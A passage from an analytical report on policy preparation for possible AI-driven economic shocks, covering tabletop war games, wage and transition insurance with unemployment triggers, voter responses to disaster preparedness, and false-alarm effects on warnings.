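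Someone then has to check whether the gap is real, because players may not know about a plan that already exists. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency games, and current or former officials filled only 17. In one game, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. When such a group says that the government has no plan, that is a useful lead to investigate.

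Finding a real gap can change a decision even when the crisis is no more likely than before. A ministry might believe it could start emergency payments within a month, until an official points out during a game that the payments need a new law and new software, which would take 14 months. If the ministry expects about six months' warning of a crisis, the chance that the warning comes too late (q) rises from nearly zero to nearly one. With the earlier figures for a 5% chance of a shock, the expected cost of waiting rises from 0.75 to 20, so spending 10 to prepare now becomes worthwhile.

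Games can also show that people haven't agreed when an emergency begins. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that players in all three sessions discussed when AI-enabled cyberattacks stop being a routine problem and become a national crisis. Officials can settle this by setting a trigger in advance. The players also faced a conflict of interest, because the state had publicly backed the company whose AI was causing trouble. Acting against the company meant admitting a failure and damaging a national asset. A trigger is more useful then if someone without a stake in the company decides when the threshold has been reached.

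These exercises cost little. If a player's time is worth $150 an hour, a two-hour game for 14 people costs $4,200 in players' time, plus the cost of RAND's staff. A game is therefore close to a no-regret measure, provided that someone acts on the results.

### What a game cannot establish

RAND told all the players in its economic games to assume a crisis, so their agreement in nearly every game is not evidence that one is coming. They would presumably have given the same warning whether the real chance of a crisis was 1% or 50%.

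The designers also choose the shock, and their choices affect the findings. In the standard format, the crisis comes 12 to 18 months after the date of the game, in a world that otherwise looks much like the present. RAND chose this period because AI is improving so quickly. The short timeframe is a fair test of present readiness, but it makes slow tools look inadequate because a measure that takes five years can't be ready in time. The crisis also usually worsens in the second turn. A critic could reasonably say that the game's design partly explains why players concluded that the government would be overwhelmed.

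The same people often design the games and interpret them. Anton Shenk, one of Sytsma's co-authors, helps design and run RAND's AI games, according to RAND's profile *Anton Shenk*. This is normal in such research, and the designers know best what happened during the games. But an outside group could write its own scenarios to test whether the findings depend on RAND's choices.

The short format probably suits a cyberattack better than an economic crisis. Security advisers might have to respond to a real attack within hours. Job losses would build up over months, in figures that officials revise and economists dispute, so recognising the crisis could be the hardest part. Players don't face that difficulty when a facilitator announces the crisis to them.

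Games also produce judgments, but a finance ministry needs numerical estimates. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, used simulations to estimate what would happen to US federal revenue if AI displaced 10% or 100% of workers. They varied whether displaced workers found new jobs and whether AI companies charged monopoly prices or sold at cost. They found revenue "highly vulnerable", particularly to the loss of high-income jobs. To see why, suppose that half of a government's revenue comes from a flat tax on wages. If AI displaces the 10% of workers who earn twice the average, the government loses a fifth of that tax, or 10% of its total revenue, just as more people claim benefits. Players in a two-hour game might ask who would pay for emergency support, but they couldn't calculate the shortfall in that time.

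Planning for good outcomes as well as bad ones would make the choice of shock less one-sided. Pringle (2026), in *Kevin Warsh has Fed staff building Wall Street-style contingencies for AI outcomes*, reports that the US Federal Reserve, under its chairman Warsh, is preparing for possibilities ranging from an AI growth boom to attacks on critical infrastructure. A central bank might have to raise interest rates in a boom and cut them in a slump, so a plan for only one could cause harm in the other.

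### Rehearsing a crisis without predicting it

Girven describes the aim of the RAND games as "not prediction but preparedness". Schools hold fire drills in the same spirit, because a fire would be terrible and a drill takes a few minutes, even if nobody is forecasting a fire. In *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, Chorev and Predd (2025) argue for planning this way because, historically, leaders rarely choose their crises. For example, the attacks of September 11 reversed George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad.

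Assuming the worst during an exercise is sensible, but a reader who sees only their title may think that the worst is likely. RAND also calls its simulated crises "plausible", but the designers make that judgment before the game and the players don't test it.

The investment research firm Citrini Research met the same difficulty in February 2026, when it published a fictional memo from June 2028 about an economic collapse caused by AI. The preface to Citrini Research's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* calls it "a scenario, not a prediction", but the title reads like the name of a historical event. In the memo, AI agents rapidly replace office workers, who then spend less, causing a self-reinforcing contraction much like the one the Ad Hoc Committee had feared in 1964. Built In's *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* welcomed the memo as a useful provocation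 but objected that imagination can only make a future seem possible, and that statistics and history are needed to show it is plausible.

Reporters can also mistake a rehearsal for a sign that the organisers expect the event. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Wargaming Response in Case of Public Revolt After Catastrophic AI Disaster*, described leading AI companies as "evidently preparing for a massive political revolt". The companies may expect one, but the war games don't show that they do, because a company could sensibly spend a few thousand dollars rehearsing for a revolt it thought 1% likely. Such publicity adds no evidence for a severe scenario but makes it more familiar, and people tend to think an event more likely once they have pictured it in detail.

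Treating a scenario as a forecast can leave a country less prepared. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that if employers or governments assume permanent automation is imminent, training and career paths could collapse, leaving too few people for essential work. Suppose a country trains 1,000 power-grid engineers a year, and each takes six years to qualify. If it stops admitting students for four years because it expects AI to do the work, and AI proves too unreliable, it will be 4,000 engineers short. Students admitted after the pause will still need six years to qualify.

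## Insurance and other aid for workers displaced by AI

A government that doesn't know whether AI will destroy many jobs can promise aid now and pay it only if the losses come. The economist Robert Litan's 2026 plan for transition insurance is one example. Supporters argue that such aid can't be an overreaction, because it costs little if few people lose their jobs. That is largely true of the payments, but the aid may arrive months late or miss the people AI harms most.

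### How transition insurance works

Transition insurance supports people who lose their jobs as they move to new ones. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Washington research organisation Brookings, proposes a version for disruption caused by AI and estimates its cost. Litan had worked on a related idea, wage insurance, since at least 2001, when he and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed it for Americans who lost a job they had held for at least two years, whatever the cause. The terms below come from that older proposal, not the AI plan.

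Once a displaced worker found a lower-paid job, the government would pay half the difference between the old wage and the new one, up to $10,000 a year. Payments would end two years after the job loss. An accountant who had earned $60,000 and took a job at $44,000 would get $8,000 a year. If the new job paid $30,000, the accountant would get the $10,000 maximum.

The two years begin on the day of the job loss, so the accountant would collect $12,000 in total after a six-month search but $8,000 after a year's search. This rewards a quick return to work, whereas ordinary unemployment insurance stops when a person finds a job.

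Until 2022 the United States ran a small wage insurance program for people aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign competition. The economists Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers just above and below the age limit and found that those who qualified returned to work sooner and earned more over the following years. The program probably paid for itself through higher taxes and lower spending on other benefits. But other jobs were available to these workers. Wage insurance pays nothing to someone who never finds one, so it suits a moderate disruption better than a collapse in hiring.

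Wage insurance also doesn't help graduates who can't find a first office job, because they have no previous wage to insure. Unemployment insurance usually excludes them too, since they have no work record. The best evidence of harm in 2026 concerned employers hiring fewer young people, so wage insurance could work as designed without helping them.

The cost depends mainly on the number of claims. In the invented figures below, the average claimant receives $10,000 in total, and administration costs a fixed $500 million a year. The last column shows the cost per person in the US labour force of 170 million.

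| New claimants a year | Total yearly cost | Cost per person in the labour force |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $1.5 billion | $9 |
| 1 million | $10.5 billion | $62 |
| 5 million | $50.5 billion | $297 |

If few people lose their jobs, the program costs little. A government could finance it with a premium on wages, general taxes or a charge on AI companies. A wage premium is the easiest to collect because employers already report wages, but it takes money from the people the program protects. A charge on AI companies would require officials to decide which companies count, which would be difficult because nearly every large firm uses AI.

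In *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes financial assets that pay out only if machines take most jobs. Technology firms could buy them for their employees, and cities could buy them for their residents. The insurance costs less when the event is less likely, so he considers it a wise precaution whatever the odds. He estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk costs about $300 a year.

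That $300 covers only one year's lost wages. If the job never came back, covering twenty years of wages would cost about $6,000 a year, ignoring interest. Fixed costs also matter more as the risk falls. At a risk of 0.1%, a fair premium for one year's wages is $30, and a $50 handling fee would more than double it. One critic objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment changed society for the worse. Hanson replied that society would suffer less if more people had insurance.

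### Starting aid by trigger

The *AI Disruption Plan* from Third Way, a centrist American think tank, includes wage insurance and jobless benefits that expand automatically when conditions worsen. With an automatic trigger, workers don't have to wait for Congress to pass a law.

The best-known trigger for such aid is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm devised in 2019 to start payments to households early in a recession. The rule is met when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months is at least half a percentage point above the lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months.

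Suppose that unemployment has been 4.0% for more than a year and that firms begin replacing workers with AI in January.

| Month | Unemployment rate | Three-month average | Rise above the low |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 4.0% | 4.00% | 0.00 |
| January | 4.1% | 4.03% | 0.03 |
| February | 4.2% | 4.10% | 0.10 |
| March | 4.4% | 4.23% | 0.23 |
| April | 4.6% | 4.40% | 0.40 |
| May | 4.8% | 4.60% | 0.60 |

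By May, about 1.4 million more Americans are unemployed. The May figures meet the rule, but the government doesn't publish them until early June. If agencies then need a month to start paying, the extra money arrives in July, six months after the first layoffs.

Whether this delay matters depends on the aid. Most states pay unemployment benefits for up to 26 weeks (Casselman, 2026, *Congress Is Doing Little to Prepare for Potential A.I. Job Losses*). Someone laid off in mid-January would use them up in mid-July, just as an extension began. In a state that pays for only 12 weeks, the same person would have been without benefits since April. A training system takes years to build, so work on it would have to start before the trigger.

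The rule responds faster to a severe shock. If unemployment rose by half a percentage point a month, the February figures would meet it. But at 0.03 points a month, unemployment would rise by only 0.36 points a year and never meet the rule, even though after five years it would be 5.8%, with about 3 million more people out of work. A government worried about slow displacement could add a second trigger based on the level of unemployment, say 5.5%.

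A more sensitive trigger produces more false alarms. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would start help only one month sooner in the table, and many small fluctuations would also trigger it. Even the usual threshold gave a false alarm in the summer of 2024, when US figures met the Sahm rule partly because more people had entered the labour force and were looking for work, but no recession followed.

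The unemployment rate also misses people who stop looking for work. Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* proposes an "AI Dividend", a payment to the public that could start after a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work. It could also start if wages were squeezed in affected sectors, or if AI raised productivity quickly without matching job growth. These triggers would catch some harm that the Sahm rule misses. But the share of people working or looking for work also falls as the population ages, so the trigger based on it would have to adjust for age.

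### What the policy packages propose

*Economic Policy for AGI*, written by Jacobs and Imas (2026) for the DeepMind Institute, assesses eleven policies. It considers whether each would give people more control over their lives and strengthen democracy, protect people's welfare, be feasible, and remain useful across different AI scenarios.

By these tests, wage insurance looks feasible because governments already hold wage records. It also protects welfare in a moderate disruption, but it is not robust across scenarios because it stops helping when there are no new jobs to take.

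The DeepMind Institute has close ties to Google, an AI developer. Jacobs and Imas both work at Google DeepMind, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, reports that the institute's three directors are senior figures at Google or Google DeepMind. The institute says its essays are not Google's official view, but Google would gain if governments helped displaced workers with public money instead of restricting AI or taxing its developers. The institute's rankings are therefore worth comparing with those of researchers who have no such interest.

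A separate Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, uses several software agents to evaluate 24 measures automatically. It recommends a phased "least regret" strategy based on a negative income tax, the payment to low-income households that Americans debated in the 1960s. Automatic scoring makes it easy to compare many measures, but the scores depend on the assumptions built into the evaluation and can't replace trials with real workers.

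A negative income tax would fill some of the gaps in transition insurance. Suppose it guarantees $12,000 a year, and the payment falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned. A graduate without a job would get the full $12,000, and nobody would have to prove that AI was to blame. The accountant who now earns $44,000 would get nothing, because payments end once earnings reach $24,000. A negative income tax protects people from poverty but not from a large fall in pay, which wage insurance covers.

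Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sorts policies into brakes, steers, buffers and shifts. In this report's terms, brakes are a form of restriction, while buffers such as transition insurance are preparation. Brookings' *Ways to help workers suffering from AI-related job losses* also recommends health benefits that people can keep when they change jobs. Many Americans get health insurance through an employer and may lose it along with their wages.

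The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, another research organisation, concentrates on helping workers now. Its *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about AI "is no excuse for failing to enact policies that can assist workers today". That is a good argument for measures worth taking whether or not a shock comes, but not for those that are useful only after one.

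### Which measures would be worth having anyway

The table sorts the main proposals by what happens if AI destroys few jobs.

| Measure | Result if few jobs are lost | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Faster benefit offices and better job data | Help in ordinary recessions | No-regret |
| Small trials of wage insurance | Evidence on what works, at low cost | Close to no-regret |
| Health benefits that people keep between jobs | Security for anyone who changes jobs | No-regret if the price is reasonable |
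| Wage insurance for all displaced workers | Few claims, plus running costs | Cheap unless needed |
| Longer jobless benefits started by a trigger | Almost no spending | Cheap unless triggered |
| Negative income tax | Less poverty, at a continuing cost | Depends on its size |
| Mass retraining for predicted jobs | Many people trained for the wrong work | Costly if the forecast is wrong |
| Universal basic income, starting now | Very large payments every year | Costly if the forecast is wrong |
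| Limits on the use of AI | Lost benefits from AI | Costly if the forecast is wrong |

The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research organisation, recommends collecting better data and running trials of wage insurance and applied training because the outlook is so uncertain. Trials can also show whether officials are able to run a program before millions of people depend on it.

Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of need, is the clearest example of a measure that depends on the forecast. Paying $1,000 a month to 260 million American adults would cost about $3.1 trillion a year, roughly 300 times the cost of wage insurance for a million claimants. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that a basic income might also reduce productivity and how much people work, but suggests that some version may be necessary if machines do nearly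 all the work.

The same paper shows that equal payments alone don't change the spread of incomes. If one person has $20,000 and another has $100,000, giving each $12,000 leaves them $80,000 apart. The poorer person gains proportionally more, but only the taxes that pay for the program can narrow the dollar gap.

Basic income and wage insurance also have different effects in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model of AI layoffs. In the earlier example, replacing a worker saved a firm 30 but removed 50 of spending from the market, and firms make such layoffs whenever at least two of them compete. A basic income raises everyone's spending but changes neither figure, so firms still replace too many workers. Wage insurance that replaced 60% of the lost spending would reduce the loss from 50 to 20. The layoff would still happen, but firms together would no longer lose more than they saved. This assumes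 that paying for the insurance doesn't reduce spending elsewhere.

### Can aid that waits for a shock be an overreaction?

Solon and Gramm, in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, argue that safety nets have failed in the past and could leave millions of workers idle. Aid that begins only when a shock triggers it partly answers this objection, but long-lasting benefits could still discourage work afterwards. Wage insurance is less open to this criticism because it pays only people who have taken a new job.

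A trigger can also release money for reasons unrelated to AI. Suppose the next decade has a 70% chance of an ordinary recession and a 5% chance of an AI shock, and either would activate the trigger. About fourteen in fifteen activations would then come from ordinary recessions. If a government presented the program as protection from AI, critics could fairly call most of its spending an overreaction to AI.

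Supporters can reply that a worker who loses a job in an ordinary recession needs help too. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* recommends aid for people who lose a job "for any reason". Job losses from automation and from recessions may also coincide. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession. These are good reasons to have the program, as long as its supporters include the cost of covering ordinary recessions from the start.

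Paying people regardless of why they lost their jobs also avoids a problem that crippled an earlier program. In 1962 Congress created aid for workers who lost their jobs because of trade agreements, but workers had to show that the agreements were the main cause. Officials approved no worker's claim until 1969. Proving that AI was the cause could be harder still, because a firm might buy AI software, lose a customer and close an office in the same month, then lay off ten people.

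A program that ignores why workers lost their jobs is simpler but covers more people. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 20 million people in a normal year. If AI caused 500,000 of those losses, such a program could cover forty times as many people as one limited to losses caused by AI. Requiring two years in the old job, as Litan and Kletzer did in 2001, would exclude many of them. It would also exclude workers who changed jobs often, including many young people. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* favors relying on existing unemployment insurance, which already pays people whether or not a machine replaced them.

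That system needs repair first. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* reports that benefit claims in 2026 were not rising with unemployment. Some people did not qualify, and others struggled with the paperwork. Low claims could also keep automatic aid from starting, because an existing US program adds extra weeks of benefits only when enough workers in a state are already claiming them.

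Better software and simpler forms would help even without AI. *Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes instead that unions run unemployment benefits and retraining. Unions might reach workers who distrust government offices, and running these programmes could help them recruit members. But union membership is at a historic low, so most displaced workers would have to deal with an organisation they had never joined. A state could try the idea in one industry and compare how quickly people get paid.

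A large shock would also strain the program's finances. Suppose that 100 workers earn $60,000 each and pay 1% into an insurance fund. The fund collects $60,000, enough to pay six people $10,000 each. If 20 of the workers lose their jobs, the fund needs $200,000, and the remaining 80 would have to pay $2,500 each, more than 4% of their wages. AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* also raises the problem of fewer workers paying into social insurance.

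One answer is to tax the owners of companies that gain from AI. *A Plan for Economic Security in an AI Future* (Mills, 2025) proposes a tax on corporate equity that would start after an index of job disruption had stayed at an extreme level for six months. The government would have to borrow until the tax took effect and brought in revenue. It could probably afford this if AI had made companies more valuable, but if share prices fell in the same crisis, the tax would raise less when the need was greatest. Hanson's warning about local insurance applies here too, since a region that loses its main industry can't rely on taxing its remaining workers.

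In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine federal debt, aid for laid-off workers and taxes on capital under four AI scenarios. They stress the value of policies that work in several scenarios. An aid plan financed only by taxes on wages does not meet this standard, because those taxes raise the least money in the scenario where people most need aid.

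Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in how governments respond to AI, would match the aid to the severity of the disruption. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* favours expanded unemployment insurance for a serious disruption and reserves basic income and new sources of tax revenue for unprecedented unemployment. Anthropic says each level of aid gives officials time to judge whether they need the next. This approach reduces the risk of doing too much at once, but it works only if the first level lasts long enough for officials to prepare the second.

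Politicians can also change the rules before or during a shock. In 2021 about half of the US states ended federal pandemic benefits early. The trade program stopped accepting new claims in 2022 after Congress let its authority lapse. A future Congress could cancel a trigger to save money, or start paying before the trigger is met to win votes.

Supporters have reason to put the rules into law now, since Congress would then have to vote to stop the aid rather than to start it. A small program that already pays people may also be harder to cancel than a planned one. But legislators need some freedom to change a trigger that turns out to measure the wrong thing. The law could require a public review every two years and keep the existing rules in force until Congress replaces them. This would protect workers if Congress failed to act, but not if it voted to end the aid.

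## Why successful preparation looks unnecessary, and what false alarms cost

A politician who spends money on preparation has little to show for it if it works. American election results suggest that voters reward presidents for help after a disaster but not for protection before one, although protection seems to save several times its cost. People may also stop listening to warnings when the predicted disasters don't happen, but researchers disagree about how often this occurs. Investigators need more evidence than the absence of a disaster to judge whether a warning was right.

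### What voters reward

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra studied the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. For nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties, they matched the vote for the president's party with federal disaster spending in the county over the previous three years. They distinguished relief, which was spending after a disaster, such as payments for lost crops, from preparedness, which included prevention as well as preparation, such as flood control, training and emergency planning.

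Counties that get a lot of disaster money differ from those that don't, so Healy and Malhotra compared each county with itself over time. After allowing for the national swing, they checked whether a county gave the president's party more votes than usual when it had received more money than usual. Raising relief from $1 to $10 a person was associated with a gain of about 0.77 percentage points in the party's vote share, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. More preparedness spending brought no detectable gain, even for large projects or those finished within one presidential term.

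The government's spending matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, it spent an average of $3.05 billion on relief and $195 million on preparedness each year.

Voters may have been rewarding cheques rather than relief in general, since payments to individuals won votes but collective relief, such as clearing debris, did not. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, so the study can't show whether voters would reward preparedness spending that went to them personally.

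### What a dollar of preparation saved

Healy and Malhotra also compared disaster damage in each county with preparedness spending over the previous two election cycles. A 1% increase in spending ($6.7 million) was associated with a 0.105% reduction in damage ($49.4 million, based on average damage of $47 billion per cycle). Each extra dollar therefore saved about $7.37 in a single four-year cycle.

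Flood defences last longer than that. Healy and Malhotra assumed that the interest rate is 4% a year and that the protection wears out at 6% a year. The savings in successive cycles are then worth about $5.00, $3.40, $2.30 and so on in today's money, which adds up to about $15.

That figure is much less exact than it looks. The 95% margin of error for the first step, the saving in a single cycle, runs from about $1.60 to $13. The estimate is also an average, so the next dollar will save less if governments choose the most urgent projects first. But it counts only damage to property and crops, so any lives saved are a further benefit.

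### Whether voters dislike prevention or never hear about it

Healy and Malhotra concluded that voters "seem interested only in the cure". Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, think this conclusion confuses what voters want with what they know. When they asked 2,932 American adults in 2021 whether disaster prevention or relief should come first, 69% chose prevention and 20% relief. Respondents also rated imaginary governors seeking re-election, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention increased a governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief.

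Both sets of results could be right. Everyone in the survey learned what the governor had spent, but few real voters hear about a new drainage channel. The survey's wording also made prevention easy to like. Respondents read that with prevention, government "spends ahead to prevent a future disaster", so they didn't have to wonder whether the disaster would come or whether the money would work.

Gilens and colleagues also looked for real votes, and found 11 comparable state referendums on disaster preparedness between 1990 and 2022. Voters passed nine of them (82%). At the 75% pass rate for such referendums on all subjects, they would have passed about eight. Prevention therefore seems about as popular as other proposals, although supporters sometimes held the vote soon after a disaster.

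Politicians may also misjudge the public. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) found in *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness* that Americans were as interested in preparedness as in relief, but state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise prevention, so voters still don't hear about it.

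Distrust could produce the same result even if voters were well informed. In Gailmard and Patty's model (*Preventing Prevention*, 2019), fully rational voters know that incumbents spend too little on prevention but still re-elect them at very high rates. Only the politicians in the model know their own motives. A voter in that position who sees a large contract for a flood wall can't be sure whether it is meant to protect the town or please the builder.

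Evidence from other countries is mixed. *Natural disasters and voter gratitude* (Morvan and Paty, 2024) studied French mayors who sought re-election between 2008 and 2020. Prevention plans reduced the effect of disasters on town budgets but won the mayors no votes. *Voters Can Reward Climate Adaptation Policy* (Calacino and Martinez-Alvarez, 2025) found that a Mexico City program to help households withstand water shortages increased support for the party that ran it. Families may have rewarded the program because they could notice the difference in their own water supply.

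Visible preparation can also attract too much money. Healy and Malhotra suggest that this may have happened with airport security after the attacks of September 2001. Managers dealing with the year 2000 bug similarly had more to fear from doing too little than too much. The preparedness paradox can therefore cause underspending, but it can also shift money towards protection that people notice and away from protection they need more.

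### Whether false alarms make people ignore warnings

About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Sheltering can't stop a tornado, so it can't be the reason none occurred after these warnings.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas where different shares of tornado warnings were false alarms from 1986 to 2004, allowing for other influences such as each tornado's strength. Where the share was one standard deviation higher (a measure of how much areas typically differ), a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more.

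In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 residents of southeastern states and matched their answers with five years of local warning records. Neither the share of false alarms nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people said they took protective action. Those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they acted. But the actual share of false alarms averaged almost 88%, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false. Few respondents had experienced accurate warnings, so an effect of false alarms would have been hard to detect.

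Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, review other studies that disagree about whether false alarms make people less likely to act on warnings. In an experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn, participants used weather forecasts to decide whether to treat a town's roads against ice. Fewer false alarms increased participants' trust in the forecasts but had little effect on whether they followed them. But when Jauernic and van den Broeke surveyed 640 students, those who thought false alarms were more common were less likely to seek shelter.

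The casualty figures deserve the most weight because they measure real harm. Still, areas with many false alarms may differ in unrecorded ways, such as how hard their tornadoes are to see. The road experiment avoids that problem, though its participants were not in danger. False alarms probably do some harm, but nobody knows how much.

### What follows if false alarms do reduce trust

Sawada and colleagues modeled a community that receives flood warnings over a thousand years of simulated river levels. The community's preparedness is the average of two scores between 0 and 1. One is its memory of past floods, which halves about every 25 years if no flood comes. The other is its trust in warnings, which in the basic version rises by 0.1 after a correct warning and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a missed flood. With a preparedness score of 1, a correct warning prevents 80% of the damage.

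Suppose the memory score is 0.6 and the trust score is 0.8, which gives a preparedness score of 0.7. A correct warning then prevents about 68% of the damage. Four false alarms would lower trust to 0.4 and preparedness to 0.5, even if the memory score stayed at 0.6. The next correct warning would prevent only about 55% of the damage.

In the simulations, frequent false alarms increased losses even when responding to a warning cost nothing. Trust mattered most in communities with strong flood defences. Floods there were rare, so people forgot them, and forecasters had few chances to regain trust. But Sawada and colleagues assumed that false alarms reduce trust, so their results show the consequences of that assumption and are not evidence for it.

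### Missed disasters against false alarms

Forecasters can miss fewer disasters by issuing warnings even when the probability of disaster is lower, but they also cause more false alarms. Suppose that over many years a city has 20 storms with a 60% chance of flooding, 50 with a 20% chance and 200 with a 4% chance. If the forecasts are accurate, these groups of storms should cause 12, 10 and 8 floods respectively.

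If the whole city responds to a warning, the response costs $1 million and prevents all the damage. A flood costs $50 million if nobody responds. The last column assumes that more false alarms reduce the share of people who respond, from 90% in the top row to 80% in the middle and 50% at the bottom. Costs are in millions of dollars.

| Warn if the chance of a flood is at least | Warnings | False alarms | Missed floods | Cost if everyone responds | Cost if fewer people respond |
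|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 8 | 18 | 920 | 978 |
| 10% | 70 | 48 | 8 | 470 | 676 |
| 3% | 270 | 240 | 0 | 270 | 885 |

If everyone responds to warnings, the lowest threshold is the cheapest, even though 89% of its warnings are false. If false alarms reduce the response by the amount assumed, the middle threshold is the cheapest. The lowest would still be better if at least 67% of people responded to its warnings. The best threshold therefore depends on how much false alarms reduce the response, which researchers disagree about.

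Simmons and Sutter's results suggest that raising or lowering the threshold for issuing US tornado warnings would not reduce casualties. More accurate forecasts would, because they can reduce false alarms without missing more tornadoes. Forecasters can also publish the probability of a tornado and let people decide when to act. A hospital that needs hours to move its patients might act at 5%, while a shop might wait for 50%.

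### How the paradox becomes an excuse

Anyone who warned of a harm that didn't happen can claim that the warning prevented it. This is sometimes true, but the lack of harm is not evidence for it. Suppose people thought there was a 30% chance that a threat was real, and that preparation would stop a real threat 90% of the time. If no harm follows, the chance that the threat was real falls slightly, to about 28%. If preparation always worked, that chance would stay at 30%. The absence of harm can't make the threat more likely to have been real, however effective the preparation was.

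The excuse also works only if someone took action early enough, and on a large enough scale, that it could have prevented the harm. It fails for the automation alarm of the 1960s because Congress never adopted the main proposal. If someone warned that 10,000 firms would fail and only 500 prepared, that preparation can't explain why the other 9,500 survived unless it protected them too.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat a quiet outcome as proof that the money was wasted. In the same example, a real threat would also have passed quietly 90% of the time.

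### Evidence about a harm that did not happen

The most direct evidence comes from people who faced the same hazard without preparing. If a warning correctly implied that 20% of unprepared firms would fail, and the firms' risks were independent, there would be only about a 0.1% chance that none of 30 such firms failed. If none did, the warning was probably exaggerated. But an investigator must check that these firms were as exposed as the others and that other people's preparations did not protect them, as they protected some late starters on the year 2000 bug. Healy and Malhotra's estimate of avoided damage and the French evidence on town budgets both depend on such comparisons.

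When everyone has prepared, near misses can help investigators estimate the risk of a serious failure that hasn't happened yet. A near miss is a failure that a later safeguard caught before it did serious harm. Suppose a payment network's main system and first backup both fail five times a year, and a second backup has so far worked every time. If the second backup fails once in a hundred uses, the network will shut down about once every twenty years. The risk is higher if the same fault can disable all three systems. Organisations may hide near misses, so investigators need reliable reporting.

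Finding a fault during repair shows that a weakness existed, but not that it would have caused harm. Tests on isolated machines, like those suggested for the year 2000 bug, can show how many faults were serious. If six out of 200 tested faults would have stopped an important service, the share of serious faults is about 3%. Investigators should pick the 200 at random, because a contractor defending the cost of the work might choose the most alarming cases.

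Recording forecasts beforehand makes it harder for people to change their claims later. Forecasts are most useful if they cover outcomes both with and without preparation. For example, a forecaster might predict that 15% of unprepared hospitals and 2% of prepared ones will lose patient records. If 2% of both groups lose records, the threat was smaller than the forecaster said and the preparation probably made little difference.

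Records of what each organisation planned to do would also help. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, proposes a registry where AI companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file dated plans for responding to particular dangers. After a quiet period, investigators could compare these plans with what each organisation did, to help judge whether its response could have prevented the harm.

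### From frequent hazards to a single shock

Researchers can learn a lot about natural hazards because they are common. Healy and Malhotra studied more than 15,000 combinations of county and election, and 95% of the county records included at least one event that caused $50,000 of damage or more. A sudden technological shock might happen only once, so Healy and Malhotra's estimate of $15 saved per dollar spent on preparedness can't be used to predict what a retraining system would save in an AI crisis.

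A technological shock can also change in response to a warning. A storm takes the same path whatever forecasters say, but firms that hear a warning about AI might delay layoffs or hurry to automate before new rules arrive. This makes it harder to tell what would have happened without the warning. If the shock reached every country at once, there would be few unprepared places to compare. Comparing industries might help, as long as a crisis in one did not quickly spread to the others.

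False alarms about technology may have different effects from false tornado warnings. Sheltering from a tornado may take less than an hour, whereas preparing for a technological shock can take years and cost billions. A single expensive false alarm might therefore badly damage trust, or it might have little effect because the next warning could come from different experts and concern a different technology. Sawada and colleagues' result about rare floods is a reason to take the first possibility seriously, but it isn't conclusive.

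Mengesha argues that false alarms about AI could weaken the credibility of safety rules and create pressure to relax them, while missed warnings would let harm build up. Institutions that manage nuclear and other dangers improved partly by learning from decades of experience. Mengesha thinks AI may allow too little time for this, and that its failures could be too severe to use as lessons.

The findings about voters may apply to transformative technologies better than those about damage or warnings. If voters mostly reward money they receive themselves, a government facing job losses from AI will gain more support from sending payments than from having improved the benefit system years earlier. But without those improvements, the payments may arrive late.

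## How to tell precaution from alarmism

Because precaution means acting before the evidence is complete, a warning isn't alarmist just because it lacks proof. Lawyers and philosophers have long disagreed about how far governments should take this reasoning. Their arguments suggest eight tests that people can apply without knowing whether the harm will come. None of the seven cases, from the automation alarm to transition insurance, clearly passes all eight.

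### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle is a rule for dealing with uncertain risks, mainly to health and the environment. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* traces its appeal partly to cases such as asbestos, where proof of the link with lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage.

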